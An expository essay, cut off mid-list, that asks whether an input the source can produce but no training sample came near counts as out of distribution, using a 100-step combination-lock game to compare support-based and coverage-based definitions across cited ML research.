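# Is an input out of distribution if the source contains it but no training sample came near it?

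## The example: a million samples that all miss the high-reward region

Machine-learning researchers call an input *out of distribution* when it differs in some important way from the data that a model learned from. A distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, or to every range of outcomes when they vary continuously. The label matters because most guarantees about learned models hold only under certain conditions. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that classical statistical learning assumes that training examples and later test cases come from the same distribution, and that "out-of-distribution" is the common term for a test where they do not. A clear example is a model that learns to recognise animals from daytime photographs and then has to work at night.

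The harder case is an input that the data source could have produced, but so rarely that nothing like it appeared in the training data. It is not obvious whether such an input falls outside "the training distribution".

A clear example comes from the comments on "Ironing Out the Squiggles", an essay Zack M. Davis published in April 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion site for AI safety and related subjects. One commenter had said that sampling from a learned distribution, conditional on very high reward, is in theory optimization. Another doubted this, arguing that training doesn't constrain what a model produces under such an unusual condition. On this view, methods like the one in *Decision Transformer* (2021), which fits a model to recorded runs and then conditions it on a high score, would depend mainly on an architecture that happens to generalize well. The first commenter replied with the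 example.

### The set-up

In the example, a player presses buttons at random in a video game for twenty minutes. Each run produces a trajectory (the full record of what happened) and a reward (the score). D is the distribution of these (reward, trajectory) pairs. The commenter splits D into D1, where the reward is above 7, and D2, where it is 7 or less. Only one run in a googol (10^100) falls into D1.

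Somebody tries to learn D by drawing a million samples from it. All of them land in D2, as was overwhelmingly likely. Let X be a point in D1, a run with a reward of 30. Is X out of distribution?

The commenter says X is arguably in distribution, because the whole procedure aimed to learn D, which contains X. But X is also arguably out of distribution, because every point used in training lay in D2, so the procedure was in effect learning only D2, which does not contain X. The commenter adds that intuition favours the second answer in the game: if no training run ever got past the first mini-boss, a run that reaches the next stage looks like something new. They don't choose between the two answers and return to the argument about optimization.

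Even a small game can make the chance of success exactly one in a googol. Suppose the boss falls only if the player presses the right one of ten buttons at each of 100 moments. Random play then succeeds with probability (1/10)^100, or 10^-100. Over a million independent runs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 10^-100)^(10^6), which is very nearly 10^6 × 10^-100 = 10^-94. No realistic number of extra samples would make a success likely. A machine that had finished a billion runs every second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^26 by now, and the chance of even one success among them would be around 4 × 10^-74.

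Researchers have built roughly this game. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, it is called a combination lock. Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions*, used a "diabolical" version with 100 columns and ten actions at each step. One action leads onward, the other nine drop the player into a dead row with no way back, and the large reward is at the far end. The paper gives the probability of reaching that reward by uniformly random play as 10^-100, so the commenter's number comes up in an actual test problem.

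The example also works with two buttons. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents a lock with two actions per step as a classical case in which naive exploration fails disastrously. Random presses reveal nothing about the right sequence unless every press is right, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with the length of the lock. With two buttons and 100 steps, the chance is about 8 × 10^-31 per run, and the chance of at least one success in a million runs is only about 8 × 10^-25.

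The gap is this clear because the lock is so long. With ten buttons and a three-step lock, a million random runs will contain about a thousand successes. With six steps, they will contain one on average, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none. Around that length, the question about X would become a matter of degree. The 100-step lock avoids this ambiguity, which makes it a good example for separating definitions, though it is probably less typical of real data sets, where a region may have three examples, or thirty.

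The same arithmetic gives some idea of how close the sample comes to X. Among a million random runs on the long lock, the best will probably get the first five or six presses right before making a mistake. If we count correct presses anywhere in the run, the best will have about 27 out of 100, against an average of 10. Both are far from 100, but they are different distances from it, so anyone who claims that no training sample came near X has to specify how they measure nearness.

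### Source, sample and model

At least three different things in this story could go by the name "the distribution".

D is the *source distribution*, from which the training procedure draws. The *sample* is the finite set of points it drew, here a million runs. The *fitted distribution*, Q, is what the trained model represents. Training adjusts the model to give high probability to the sample, and the resulting model assigns a probability to every run, including runs nobody has seen. A good Q resembles D in some respects, but it is a separate distribution, and D1 is where the two could differ enormously without anyone noticing.

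Published work switches between these meanings. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) introduces "data distribution" as the arrangement of values in a dataset, which is a property of the sample. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) treats the training distribution as something a learner can access only through a dataset, so it means the source. People who talk about sampling from the distribution a model has learned mean Q.

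The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes out-of-distribution inputs at one point as lying outside the support of the training distribution, and at another as scenarios or classes that the model has not encountered during training. Switching between these descriptions usually does no harm. If a model has learned from pictures of animals and is tested on pictures of house numbers, the test pictures fit both. But X fits only the second, because it is within the support and the model never encountered anything like it.

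The *support* of a distribution is the smallest closed region that holds all of its probability. When outcomes are discrete, as with button presses, that is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. Any probability above zero is enough, so X, with probability 10^-100, belongs to the support of D.

If we treat the sample itself as a distribution, with equal weight on each drawn point, its support contains at most a million runs, and X is not one of them. Almost every other possible run is missing too. The hundred-step lock allows 10^100 sequences of presses, so a fresh random run that fails in the ordinary way has at most a 10^-94 chance of matching one in the sample. If absence from the sample were enough to put an input out of distribution, practically every new input would be out of distribution and the term would be useless. The argument for "yes" therefore also depends on which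 region X is in. The sampled points and a fresh failed run all lie in D2, but X does not.

Whether X is in the support of Q depends on the model. Many neural networks that generate sequences give every possible sequence some positive probability, so their support always includes X, even if the probability they give it is far from correct.

For continuous quantities, *density* means probability per unit of volume; for discrete ones, the probability of a single outcome plays the same part. Under random pressing, all 10^100 sequences are equally likely, so X has the same probability as each of the million sampled runs, even though it lies in a region with a probability of one in a googol. That region, D1, is rare because it contains so few sequences (just one, if the run ends with the hundredth press), while D2 contains nearly all of them. If the game had chance events of its own, the probabilities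 would no longer be equal, but an improbable point would still be different from an improbable region.

*Conditioning*, finally, means restricting a distribution to the outcomes that meet some condition and rescaling their probabilities so that they sum to one. For the condition "reward above 7" and a run x in D1, the rule is

D(x | reward > 7) = D(x) / D(D1) = 10^100 × D(x),

with zero for every run outside D1. This operation shows quite sharply how much depends on which distribution one has in mind:

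- Applied to the source, it gives a perfectly well-defined result, namely successful runs in their correct proportions.
- Applied to the sample, it gives nothing. No run out of the million meets the condition, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.
- Applied to the fitted distribution, it gives Q(x) / Q(D1), which is well defined as long as Q puts any probability on D1 at all. The result is whatever the model happens to have there.

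The two commenters seem to disagree partly because the first was thinking of conditioning on the source, or on a model that had somehow learned it perfectly, while the second was thinking of a Q fitted to an actual sample. The first conceded that no one would learn the high-reward region of D by random sampling.

### Rare or removed

In the example, the sample misses D1 because D1 is rare. A sample can also miss a region because somebody removed it. Suppose we have recordings of skilled human players, a third of whom beat the boss, and a curator deletes every run with a reward above 7 before training. The model again learns only from failed runs, but the source is now human play restricted to low rewards, a distribution in which successful runs have probability zero.

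*Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* (2021) separates the distribution behind the training set from the one behind the evaluation. A problem is in-distribution if the queries concern the same distribution that the training data are assumed to come from. In out-of-distribution learning, the two distributions need not be related. By that standard, training on random play and asking about random play is an in-distribution problem, however unlucky the sample, but training on the curated recordings and asking about human play in general is not.

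This seems sensible for the human recordings, but it gives an odd result if the curator applies the same filter to the random play. With probability 1 − 10^-94, none of the million runs has a reward above 7, so the filter deletes nothing. The training set is then unchanged, and the same training procedure would produce the same model from it. Yet X is in the support of the source before filtering and not after. No statistical test on the million samples could reliably tell the two sources apart, because the probability of any given result differs between them by at most 10^-94. So a definition based on the source's support can classify X differently even though the training data and the model are the same. It is hard to see this difference as a fact about what the model is ready for, though it might be the right fact for another purpose, such as stating the conditions of a theorem.

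In practice, the two kinds of gap call for different remedies. When a filter removed the missing runs, somebody had them and can put them back, or hold them out to test how the model performs without them. Nobody has ever seen a run that is missing because it is too rare. More samples from the same source would eventually produce one, which may be a reasonable plan if the odds are one in ten million, but at one in a googol the only option is a different source.

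Learning from reward can supply a different source that reaches the high-reward region, but not every method does. *PC-PG* (2020) includes experiments on a ten-action lock with a small penalty for each correct action. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, solved the lock when it was two steps long but failed at longer lengths because the penalties drove it into the dead states. Ramesh and colleagues used similar penalties in their 100-step lock, but gave their agent an additional reward for reaching situations whose consequences it could not yet predict. After 20 million frames, it had reached the end of the lock in all ten training runs, while an agent with an older kind of novelty bonus had reached column 46 on average. A million random runs would have used 100 million presses and most likely reached only column six. A modest amount of play can therefore reach the high-reward region, and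 the figure of 10^-100 applies only to random pressing.

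## The case for calling the point in distribution: the source contains it

The simplest argument for calling X in distribution is that random play could produce it. This argument assumes that a point is out of distribution only if it lies outside the support of D. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) adopts this definition and describes an outlier as a sample with "no possibility of being generated" by the source. It defines the support as the set of points where the density is above zero, while *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses the closed version. The two definitions of support can differ at the edge of a continuous distribution, but they are the same for button presses, and both include X.

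The definition does exclude some inputs. D is a distribution over pairs of a reward and a trajectory, and the game computes the reward from the trajectory. A failed run labelled with a reward of 30 therefore has probability zero, as does a run in which the boss falls after the wrong presses. The support separates what the game can produce from what it can't, which is the distinction someone would want when looking for corrupted files among a million recordings.

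### What speaks for it

Under this definition, the status of X doesn't depend on which samples happened to be drawn. If it did, X could change category because somebody used a different random seed or ran the sampler longer.

Probably the best argument for the definition is that it fits the usual assumption of learning theory, that training and test points are independent draws from one distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* calls test data in-distribution when inputs and labels have the same joint distribution as in training. Suppose the random player keeps playing after training and, very improbably, wins. The winning run is still a draw from D, so the assumption holds, and it would be odd to call the run out of distribution.

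This argument is limited because the survey's definition compares whole distributions, not single points. A test set built entirely from winning runs comes from D conditioned on high reward, which is a different distribution from D. By the survey's definition, the test set is out of distribution even though every point in it lies in the support of D. The argument therefore covers X when it turns up by chance, but not when somebody deliberately selects for it.

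A further advantage concerns coordinates. Suppose players finish some level in between one and three minutes, with every time equally likely. The density of finishing times is constant, so a rule that treats low-density points as outliers has nothing to go on. Now record the speed, v = 1/t, instead of the time t. To get the density of the speeds, we have to account for how the change stretches or squeezes each stretch of the scale:

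density of v = (density of t) × |dt/dv| = (1/2) × t².

When runs are measured in levels per minute, the density is lowest for the fastest runs. A threshold that excludes the least dense 5% then flags every run shorter than 1.1 minutes, although the runs themselves haven't changed. The support has different end points in the two descriptions (one to three minutes, or a third of a level to one level per minute), but it contains the same runs.

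In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) propose the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, the result of anomaly detection should not depend on a continuous, invertible change of coordinates. They show that density-based methods violate this principle even when the model has learned the density perfectly, because a suitable change of coordinates can give each point any desired density. Yoon and colleagues cite this result in an appendix as a reason to prefer the support to the density, since such a change can't move a point into or out of the support.

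This advantage matters less for X than for photographs or finishing times. Button sequences are discrete, and renaming them doesn't change their probabilities, so a probability threshold would be as stable as the support.

### What a bound on average error implies about X

Calling an input in distribution is presumably useful in practice only if it helps us predict how the model will perform. The usual guarantee concerns average error. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* distinguishes the true risk, a model's average error over the source, from the empirical risk, its average error over the sample. With independent draws from the same source, the empirical risk converges to the true risk as the sample grows. A generalization bound gives an upper limit, valid with high probability, on how much the true risk exceeds the empirical risk. This limit shrinks with more samples and usually grows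 with the flexibility of the class of models.

The simplest case is a test on fresh samples. Suppose a model predicts whether a run's reward is above 7, its error is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, and it makes no mistakes on a million new random runs. If its true error rate were p, the chance of no mistakes would be (1 − p)^1,000,000, which is less than 1% once p exceeds about 4.6 × 10^-6. So with 99% confidence, its average error over D is at most about 4.6 in a million. Every input this bound covers is in distribution.

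Now split the average by region:

error over D = D(D1) × (error on D1) + D(D2) × (error on D2).

Since D(D1) = 10^-100 and the error on D1 can't exceed 1, total failure on D1 adds at most 10^-100 to the average error. The 4.6 in a million allowed by the guarantee is about 10^94 times larger. A model that recognises every winning run and a model that gets all of them wrong could therefore have the same guarantee.

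More generally, if the average error over D is at most ε, then the average error within a region A is at most ε / D(A). For the three-step lock, where random play wins one run in a thousand, the same test result limits the error on winning runs to 0.46%. For the six-step lock the formula gives 4.6, which is no limit, since the error can't exceed 1. The three-step, six-step and hundred-step locks all have their winning runs in the support, but the guarantee limits the error on those runs only for the three-step lock. I.i.d. theory does cover X, in the sense that X counts towards the average, but X has almost no weight in it.

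The cap on the error matters because an uncapped penalty can be infinite. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the outcome, a model that gave X a probability of exactly zero has an infinite average penalty. But a model that gave X a probability of 10^-1,000,000 has an average penalty of only about 2 × 10^-94, so even this kind of score hardly constrains D1 in practice.

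A trained network has shown the same gap between average error and error at particular points. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which a network had to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million samples. Yet most axes of its ellipsoidal decision boundary ended inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so it misclassified some points on the spheres. These points lie in the support, and anyone searching for mistakes could find them despite the tiny average error.

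### Sources that leave nothing out

A Gaussian has positive density everywhere. If we model adult heights as a Gaussian with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, heights of ten metres and minus one metre are both in distribution. The same problem arises when we train one language model on text sampled from another. If the first model gives every string a positive probability, no string is out of distribution for the second, however garbled. A common sampling setting that discards unlikely words would shrink the support enormously but might leave the typical text much the same.

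The random player is a source of this kind. It can produce every sequence of a hundred presses, so under the support definition only cases that break the rules of the game are out of distribution. The definition therefore can't be used to detect unfamiliar play.

A tiny change can also give a source full support. Suppose that once in 10^100 runs, the recording software fails and saves random pixels. Every possible video is now in the support. No realistic amount of data would reveal the change, just as none would reveal the filter that removes winning runs from random play.

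One can reply that full support is often an artefact of a convenient model. Heights can't be negative, for example, and their true distribution surely stops somewhere. Le Lan and Dinh assume a density above zero everywhere, so there are no outliers under the support definition, and their question of how to pick out the strange points remains open. But the reply requires us to know where the true source stops, and it is hard to see how anyone would find that out for photographs or text. In their experiments, Yoon and colleagues use everyday photographs from a standard data set as inliers, and pictures of house numbers and celebrities' faces as outliers. They explain that the standard test sets count as outliers by human prior knowledge. This seems sensible, but it is a judgement about what the pictures show rather than a measurement of zero density.

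### Which source did the designer intend?

So far D has been random play, because that is what the training procedure sampled. But someone could object that random play was only a convenient way to collect data, and that the real subject was the game. Describing the task differently changes D, which might change whether X is in distribution even though the model stays the same.

*Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (Kaur, Ji and colleagues, 2023) builds a definition on this idea. Its example is a classifier that distinguishes sitting birds from flying birds, trained on pictures of birds sitting in trees and flying in the sky. Users will also expect the classifier to recognise a bird sitting on snow. The paper therefore introduces an *intended distribution*, whose support contains the training distribution's support and more. A bird on snow is in distribution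 by this standard, but a tree without a bird is not.

The change matters in practice. For a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds, five existing detectors scored only 23% to 42% at detecting pictures of water or land with no bird, apparently because the backgrounds looked familiar. A method by Kaur and colleagues that uses a second network to pick out the relevant part of the picture scored 99%.

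In the game example, a designer who intends to model human play, a third of which beats the boss, should clearly count X as in distribution. A designer who intends to model random pressing should also count it as in distribution under the support definition, although its probability is only 10^-100. The designer can answer the objection by stating which source is meant, and should do so in the description of the training data, so that others can check the data against it. I.i.d. sampling theory requires a specified source anyway.

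I think the reply is right, but the guarantee on average error applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples. If the designer samples random play and intends human play, a low error on random play implies nothing about the third of human runs that win. To bridge this gap, Kaur and colleagues have to assume that extracting the relevant part of each training image yields a distribution close to the intended one, with probabilities that differ by at most some δ. They can then estimate the intended distribution to within δ as the training set grows. But if δ is one in a thousand, an outcome that the designer expects once in a thousand cases could be absent from training.

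Naming the source doesn't settle the status of X under the paper's formal definition either, because the definition includes only points with an intended probability above some ε greater than zero. If random play is the intended source, every run has a probability of 10^-100, so the definition includes all the runs if ε is below that and none otherwise. The paper's approach of looking only at the relevant part of an input would avoid this. If the relevant part is whether the boss fell, failure has a probability of almost 1 and success has 10^-100, so any ordinary choice of ε makes X out of distribution.

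### Whether samples can reveal the support

Even with the source settled, a user who sees only samples has to work out whether a new point belongs to it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, and Garov and Chaudhuri study a detector that trains on samples from one distribution and then receives points from a mixture of that distribution and a second one it has never seen. Each new point comes from the second distribution with probability α, and the detector has to decide which distribution produced it. Detection is *learnable* for a class of such pairs if some training method, given enough samples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error on every pair in the class.

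In this set-up, the correct answer depends on where a point came from. The same run can count as in distribution one day and out of distribution the next, which can't happen under the support definition. But the theorems depend heavily on how the two supports relate.

The two distributions overlap if, for example, the second comes from an expert who always wins and X is the only winning sequence. X then has a probability of 10^-100 under random play and 1 under expert play, and no detector can tell an expert's X from a lucky one. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that zero error is impossible when the distributions overlap like this. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if α is unknown and the available detectors include ones that are perfect on each distribution taken separately. The best verdict on the shared points depends on α, and the training data contain no information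 about it. If α is known in advance, some overlapping cases are learnable.

This impossibility holds in the game, but the unavoidable error is only the smaller of (1 − α) × 10^-100 and α, which is never more than 10^-100. A detector that attributes every winning run to the expert is accurate enough for any practical purpose, even though it contradicts the support definition each time it calls X an outlier.

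Disjoint supports remove the ambiguity about individual points, but they don't make detection learnable in general. Fang and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, detection is not learnable when the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension. VC dimension is a standard measure of flexibility, and a finite one is usually enough for ordinary supervised learning. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, they find that detection is learnable across all disjoint pairs only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a stronger result, that detection is impossible in general even if any detector is allowed and the number of samples can depend on the unknown source. No method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every disjoint pair. When half the inputs are outliers (α = 1/2), this bound is 25%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

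Any finite sample is compatible with too many sources. A million failed runs, for instance, fit both random play and its filtered version. A cautious detector has to reject points that might belong to the second distribution, so it also rejects much of the first.

The game has finitely many button sequences, so the finite case applies, and detection is learnable if the class of detectors is rich enough. A detector could memorise the training runs and flag everything else. This would work with enough samples, but after a million it would still flag practically every new random run.

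Garov and Chaudhuri add geometric assumptions to get more useful detectors. If the second distribution lies more than a known distance from the support of the first, a detector can accept everything within that distance of a sampled point. If the first distribution has a density and a convex support (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the detector can accept the region that the samples enclose. Limits on how sharply a density can change also help. All of these methods judge a new point by its position relative to the samples, so even someone who accepts the support definition usually has to ask how near the samples came to the point.

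## The case for calling it out of distribution: no sample came near it

The opposite answer defines a point as out of distribution if the sample contains too few points similar to it, whatever the source contains. *Coverage* is the extent to which the sample includes such similar points. This definition needs a measure of similarity and a threshold for "too few". *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, uses a definition of this kind. It classes a set of pictures as out of distribution because their content rarely overlaps with the training data of open-source models. At 95% confidence, the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of those models.

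### Two laboratories, one model

The main argument for coverage uses the filter that removes winning runs from random play. Suppose laboratory A trains a model on a million runs from D, and laboratory B trains one on a million runs from the filtered source. If both use the same random numbers, initial weights and training code, they will almost certainly get the same sample and therefore the same model.

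This model gives the same output on X in both laboratories, yet under the support definition X is out of distribution in only one of them. Under the coverage definition, X must be classified the same way in both, because the training samples are the same.

The argument assumes that the label "out of distribution" should indicate how well training prepared the model for an input. Someone stating the conditions of a theorem need not accept that assumption.

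A defender of the support definition can also reply that more sampling would eventually give A a winning run but would never give B one. This difference matters on a seven-step lock, where another ten million runs would produce one win on average. Calling X in distribution there implies that A can close the gap by collecting more of the same data. On the hundred-step lock, the difference is real but has no practical use, because A would need about 10^100 draws.

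Under the coverage definition, whether X is out of distribution can depend on the random seed, which was an objection in the argument for support. With the six-step lock, some million-run samples contain a win and others don't. It seems reasonable for the label to differ between these samples, because a model trained on a win could learn from it and the other model couldn't. With the hundred-step lock, the seed makes practically no difference.

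### Why an exact match is too much to ask

The simplest coverage rule calls a point out of distribution if the sample doesn't contain that exact point. Under this rule, practically every new failed run would be out of distribution along with X, as the arithmetic for the lock showed.

The same thing happens with text. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, take a language model's training support to be the set of sequences that it saw in training. They point out that users almost never type one of those exact sequences, so nearly all real prompts lie outside the support. To say anything useful about such prompts, they need a distance from a prompt x to the set S of training sequences:

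d(x, S) = the smallest value of M(x, s) over all s in S.

M can be the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ. Their method tries to make the model behave similarly on neighbouring texts by inserting synonyms at random places before the model predicts the next word, both in training and in use. They report better predictions outside the training support and competitive ones inside it.

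### The nearest sampled run

On the hundred-step lock, the sampled run closest to X agrees with it on about 27 presses, so their Hamming distance is about 73. The same calculation applies to any other sequence of presses, so a new failed run will also be about 73 presses from its nearest neighbour in the sample.

A distance threshold doesn't distinguish X from an ordinary failed run. In *Local Support Learning*, Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a "union of spheres" rule, which accepts every point within a fixed radius of some sampled point. With Hamming distance and a radius of 75 presses, the rule accepts all but about two in a million new random runs. At 70 presses, it rejects about 98% of them. But at either radius, X is as likely to be accepted as an ordinary failed run, because random pressing makes all sequences equally likely. By this measure, the sample covers X as well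 as it covers any other sequence.

Most people would say that we should compare the situations the player reaches instead of the buttons. The best sampled run gets to about column six, while X goes through all one hundred columns, so around 94 of its situations appear nowhere in the sample. A failed run usually drops into the dead row within the first few presses and spends the rest of the game in situations that are common in the sample. By this comparison, X is clearly out of distribution and the failed run is clearly in, which agrees with the intuition in the original example.

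Another option is to judge similarity by effect. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) counts an input as covered if one can reach it from the training inputs by swapping fragments that have behaved alike. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly proposes that, in tasks that combine several operations, a combination should count as unseen if the overall function it computes is new, rather than if its exact sequence of operations was absent from training.

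In the lock, the nine wrong buttons at any step have the same effect, and nothing the player presses after a mistake matters. Swapping presses that don't affect the result can turn a sampled failed run into other failed runs, but never into X, because correcting the last mistake changes the result. X therefore again counts as out of distribution, which matches intuition. However, the sample alone would hardly reveal which swaps are harmless. Learning this by comparison would require pairs of runs that differ only in a short fragment, and a million random runs contain practically no such pairs, so somebody who already knows the rules of the game has to identify the harmless swaps.

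### From a range to a convex hull

With only one variable, the range of the sampled values is a natural measure of coverage. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (Nzoyem, 2026) defines the support of a finite set of points as the range they cover, and calls a problem "out of support" when the training and test ranges don't overlap. It also describes the test region as having zero training density. X meets only the first description, because the sampled rewards stop at 7 or below but the density at a reward of 30 is positive under D. By the range definition, X is therefore out of support, whereas a new failed run will almost always fall inside the range.

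Nzoyem's method is designed to predict beyond the range of its training data. It picks an anchor point, divides the training data into rings by distance from that point, and fits a separate straight-line model to each ring. A further model learns how the weights of these lines change from one ring to the next. The method then extends that pattern to rings that contain no training data.

He tested it on a noisy wave with an upward trend, and on air-quality data where the task was to predict one sensor's reading from another's. For the second task, he kept all the high readings of the input sensor for the test. The mean squared errors were:

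| Method | Wave, in range | Wave, out of range | Air quality, in range | Air quality, out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.0002 | 2.37 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian process | 0.00002 | 1.40 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Engression | 0.51 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Nzoyem's method | 0.002 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

On the wave, the new method had by far the lowest error outside the range, but that error was still nearly 200 times its error inside. The air-quality results are perhaps more interesting for the definition, because three of the four methods did better outside the range than inside. Whether a point is out of range therefore depends on where it lies, and doesn't determine how badly a model will do there. Nzoyem also notes that his method tends to be as confident outside the range as inside it, so users could not rely on its error bars as a warning.

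With several variables, the usual counterpart of the range is the *convex hull*, the smallest convex region that contains all the sampled points. A point is in the hull if it is a weighted average of sampled points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Many researchers call prediction inside the hull interpolation and prediction outside it extrapolation, and they expect models to be better at interpolation.

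In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue that this distinction is of little use for modern data. They start from a theorem about points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls in the convex hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. That threshold is about 10^13 points for d = 100, and about 10^115 for d = 784, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit. Real images are not spread uniformly through a ball, so these figures are only a guide.

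Balestriero and colleagues show that this problem can remain even when the data depend on only a few variables, as photographs of a turning face do. In one experiment, all their data lie on a curve, so a single number determines each point, but the curve bends through many dimensions. The sample needed to keep new points inside the hull still grows exponentially with the number of those dimensions. A circle gives some idea of why. The hull of any finite sample of its points is a polygon, and every new point on the circle lies outside that polygon unless it coincides with a corner.

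They also tested features from a trained image network, which describes each picture by 512 numbers. With ten of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% to 95% of test pictures fell in the hull of the training pictures, depending on the data set. With 30 numbers, the figure was 14% for handwritten digits, 1% for a data set with a million training photographs, and 0% for a smaller set of photographs. Networks often do very well on these standard test pictures. The paper concludes that being outside the hull is not a good indicator of poor performance.

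The result is even more extreme for the lock. If we represent each press by ten numbers, with a 1 for the chosen button and a 0 for the others, no sequence is an average of different ones, because an average has a 1 in a position only if all the averaged sequences do. X therefore lies outside the hull, but so does every new failed run. Like the demand for an exact match, the hull test fails to distinguish X from those runs.

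Some later work still uses the hull. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) predicts that language models will fail catastrophically on tasks whose parameters lie outside the hull of the training examples. This seems hard to maintain if there are many parameters, since nearly every new task would then be outside the hull, including tasks that models handle well. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) takes the opposite lesson from Balestriero and colleagues. It considers an enlarged hull as the region in which to trust a learned model inside an optimization problem, because the ordinary hull may be too conservative.

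### Similarity in learned features

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but disputes the conclusion. He trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs. He then compressed the activity of the 128 units in the last layer before the decision, using an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Eight numbers, or even four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In that smaller space, the vast majority of test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures.

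The two papers report similar results, and both find most test points inside the hull when they use about ten dimensions or fewer. They disagree on whether to count the dimensions that the data bend through or the smaller number that remain after an autoencoder straightens out the bends. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) suggests that both accounts are probably right, and that most predictions are close to interpolation along the curved surface where the data lie and are also extrapolation from the hull.

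Bonnasse-Gahot's second finding, which matters more for the definition, is that distance to the nearest training picture was clearly a better guide to accuracy than membership of the hull. He could compare the two because, with a 16-number description, only about half of the test pictures fell in the hull. Pictures outside the hull but close to a training picture were likely to be classified correctly, while pictures inside it were classified less reliably the further they were from the training set. Once he took distance into account, membership of the hull had no reliable effect. There were exceptions for some distance measures in the weakest networks, and all the experiments used small networks and simple data. The results still support a coverage definition based on nearness, as long as one measures nearness in a suitable space.

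It is less clear whether X would be far from the training runs when distance is measured in learned features. A network that only has to predict whether a run wins can be right on all million training runs by always answering "no". Training would do little to produce features that separate the sixth column from the hundredth, so the network may well represent X much like any other run. A network that has to predict the next screen might represent the later stages as something very unusual. X could therefore count as out of distribution under one network's features but not the other's, even if both networks trained on the same runs. Laboratories A and B would still agree, since they have the same model and therefore the same features.

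Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, score a language model's inputs with a sparse autoencoder, which describes the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The score rises when the autoencoder reconstructs the activity badly or uses features that rarely occur in its training data. So that they knew what was out of distribution, they trained a small model from scratch on simple stories without typos. Putting a typo into every word raised the number of active features by nearly 30%.

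They then tested Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model trained on a broad collection of text. Typos in only 5% of the words in a set of exam questions reduced its accuracy from 66.7% to 51%, and the number of active features rose too. This shows that the score responds to something that hurts performance, but not quite that the sample lacked similar inputs, because Llama's training text presumably contained a great many typos. An input can be hard for a model for reasons other than poor coverage.

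### Why training doesn't reveal where the support ends

Ben-Kish and colleagues explain why the training objective alone can't teach a second model to recognise the support of the source, and so can't spare us from choosing a similarity measure. They want to fine-tune a language model on new data without damaging what it already does well, so they add a gate that should apply the new weights only to inputs from the support of the new data. The gate can err by rejecting part of the support, which they call the deficit, or by accepting points outside it, which they call the excess.

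A training objective is an average over the new data. Points outside the support have no weight in that average, so the objective doesn't change if the gate accepts more of them. Two gates can therefore score the same in training but accept very different regions, and choosing between them requires something other than the new data.

Adding examples of what to reject doesn't necessarily help. In one of the paper's examples, the new data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the examples to reject are spread evenly between 2 and 3, and inputs can be anywhere from −10 to 10. A classifier that accepts everything below 1.5 classifies both sets correctly. But it also accepts everything from −10 to 0, a region that is ten times as long as the range of the new data and contains no examples of either kind.

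The region above a reward of 7 has a weight of 10^-100 in laboratory A's objective and zero in laboratory B's. A gate could not learn from either weight what to do there, even though A's gate should accept winning runs and B's should reject them. The paper's theory excludes cases like A's, because it assumes that the density is at least some fixed positive value everywhere in the support. When D is described by its rewards, it has the kind of low-density edge that this assumption is meant to exclude.

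All the remedies Ben-Kish and colleagues consider require something from outside the data. The union of spheres requires a radius and must store more points as the sample grows. It also rejects gaps inside the support until samples fill them. A density model requires an assumption about the density's shape. An alternative is to train against reference points spread over the whole space, but this may take a very large number of them. The gate they use in practice compares two Gaussian mixtures, one fitted to the new data and one to a small sample of general text. It still opened on about 16% of the words and word fragments from unrelated tasks, or 5% after they smoothed its decisions over time. The model kept 96.6% of its earlier performance without smoothing and 98.8% with it, so an imperfect estimate of the support was good enough for their purpose.

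### What is similar for a language model?

In the game, one can at least name the candidates: buttons, situations, rewards, effects. For a language model, it's hard even to list them. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues for training AI systems on a wider range of ethical decisions, and it describes degrees of being out of distribution with a map in which the training data are an island. Its example is a network that learns to recognise forks:

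- A new fork of a familiar design, seen from a familiar angle, is near the edge of the island.
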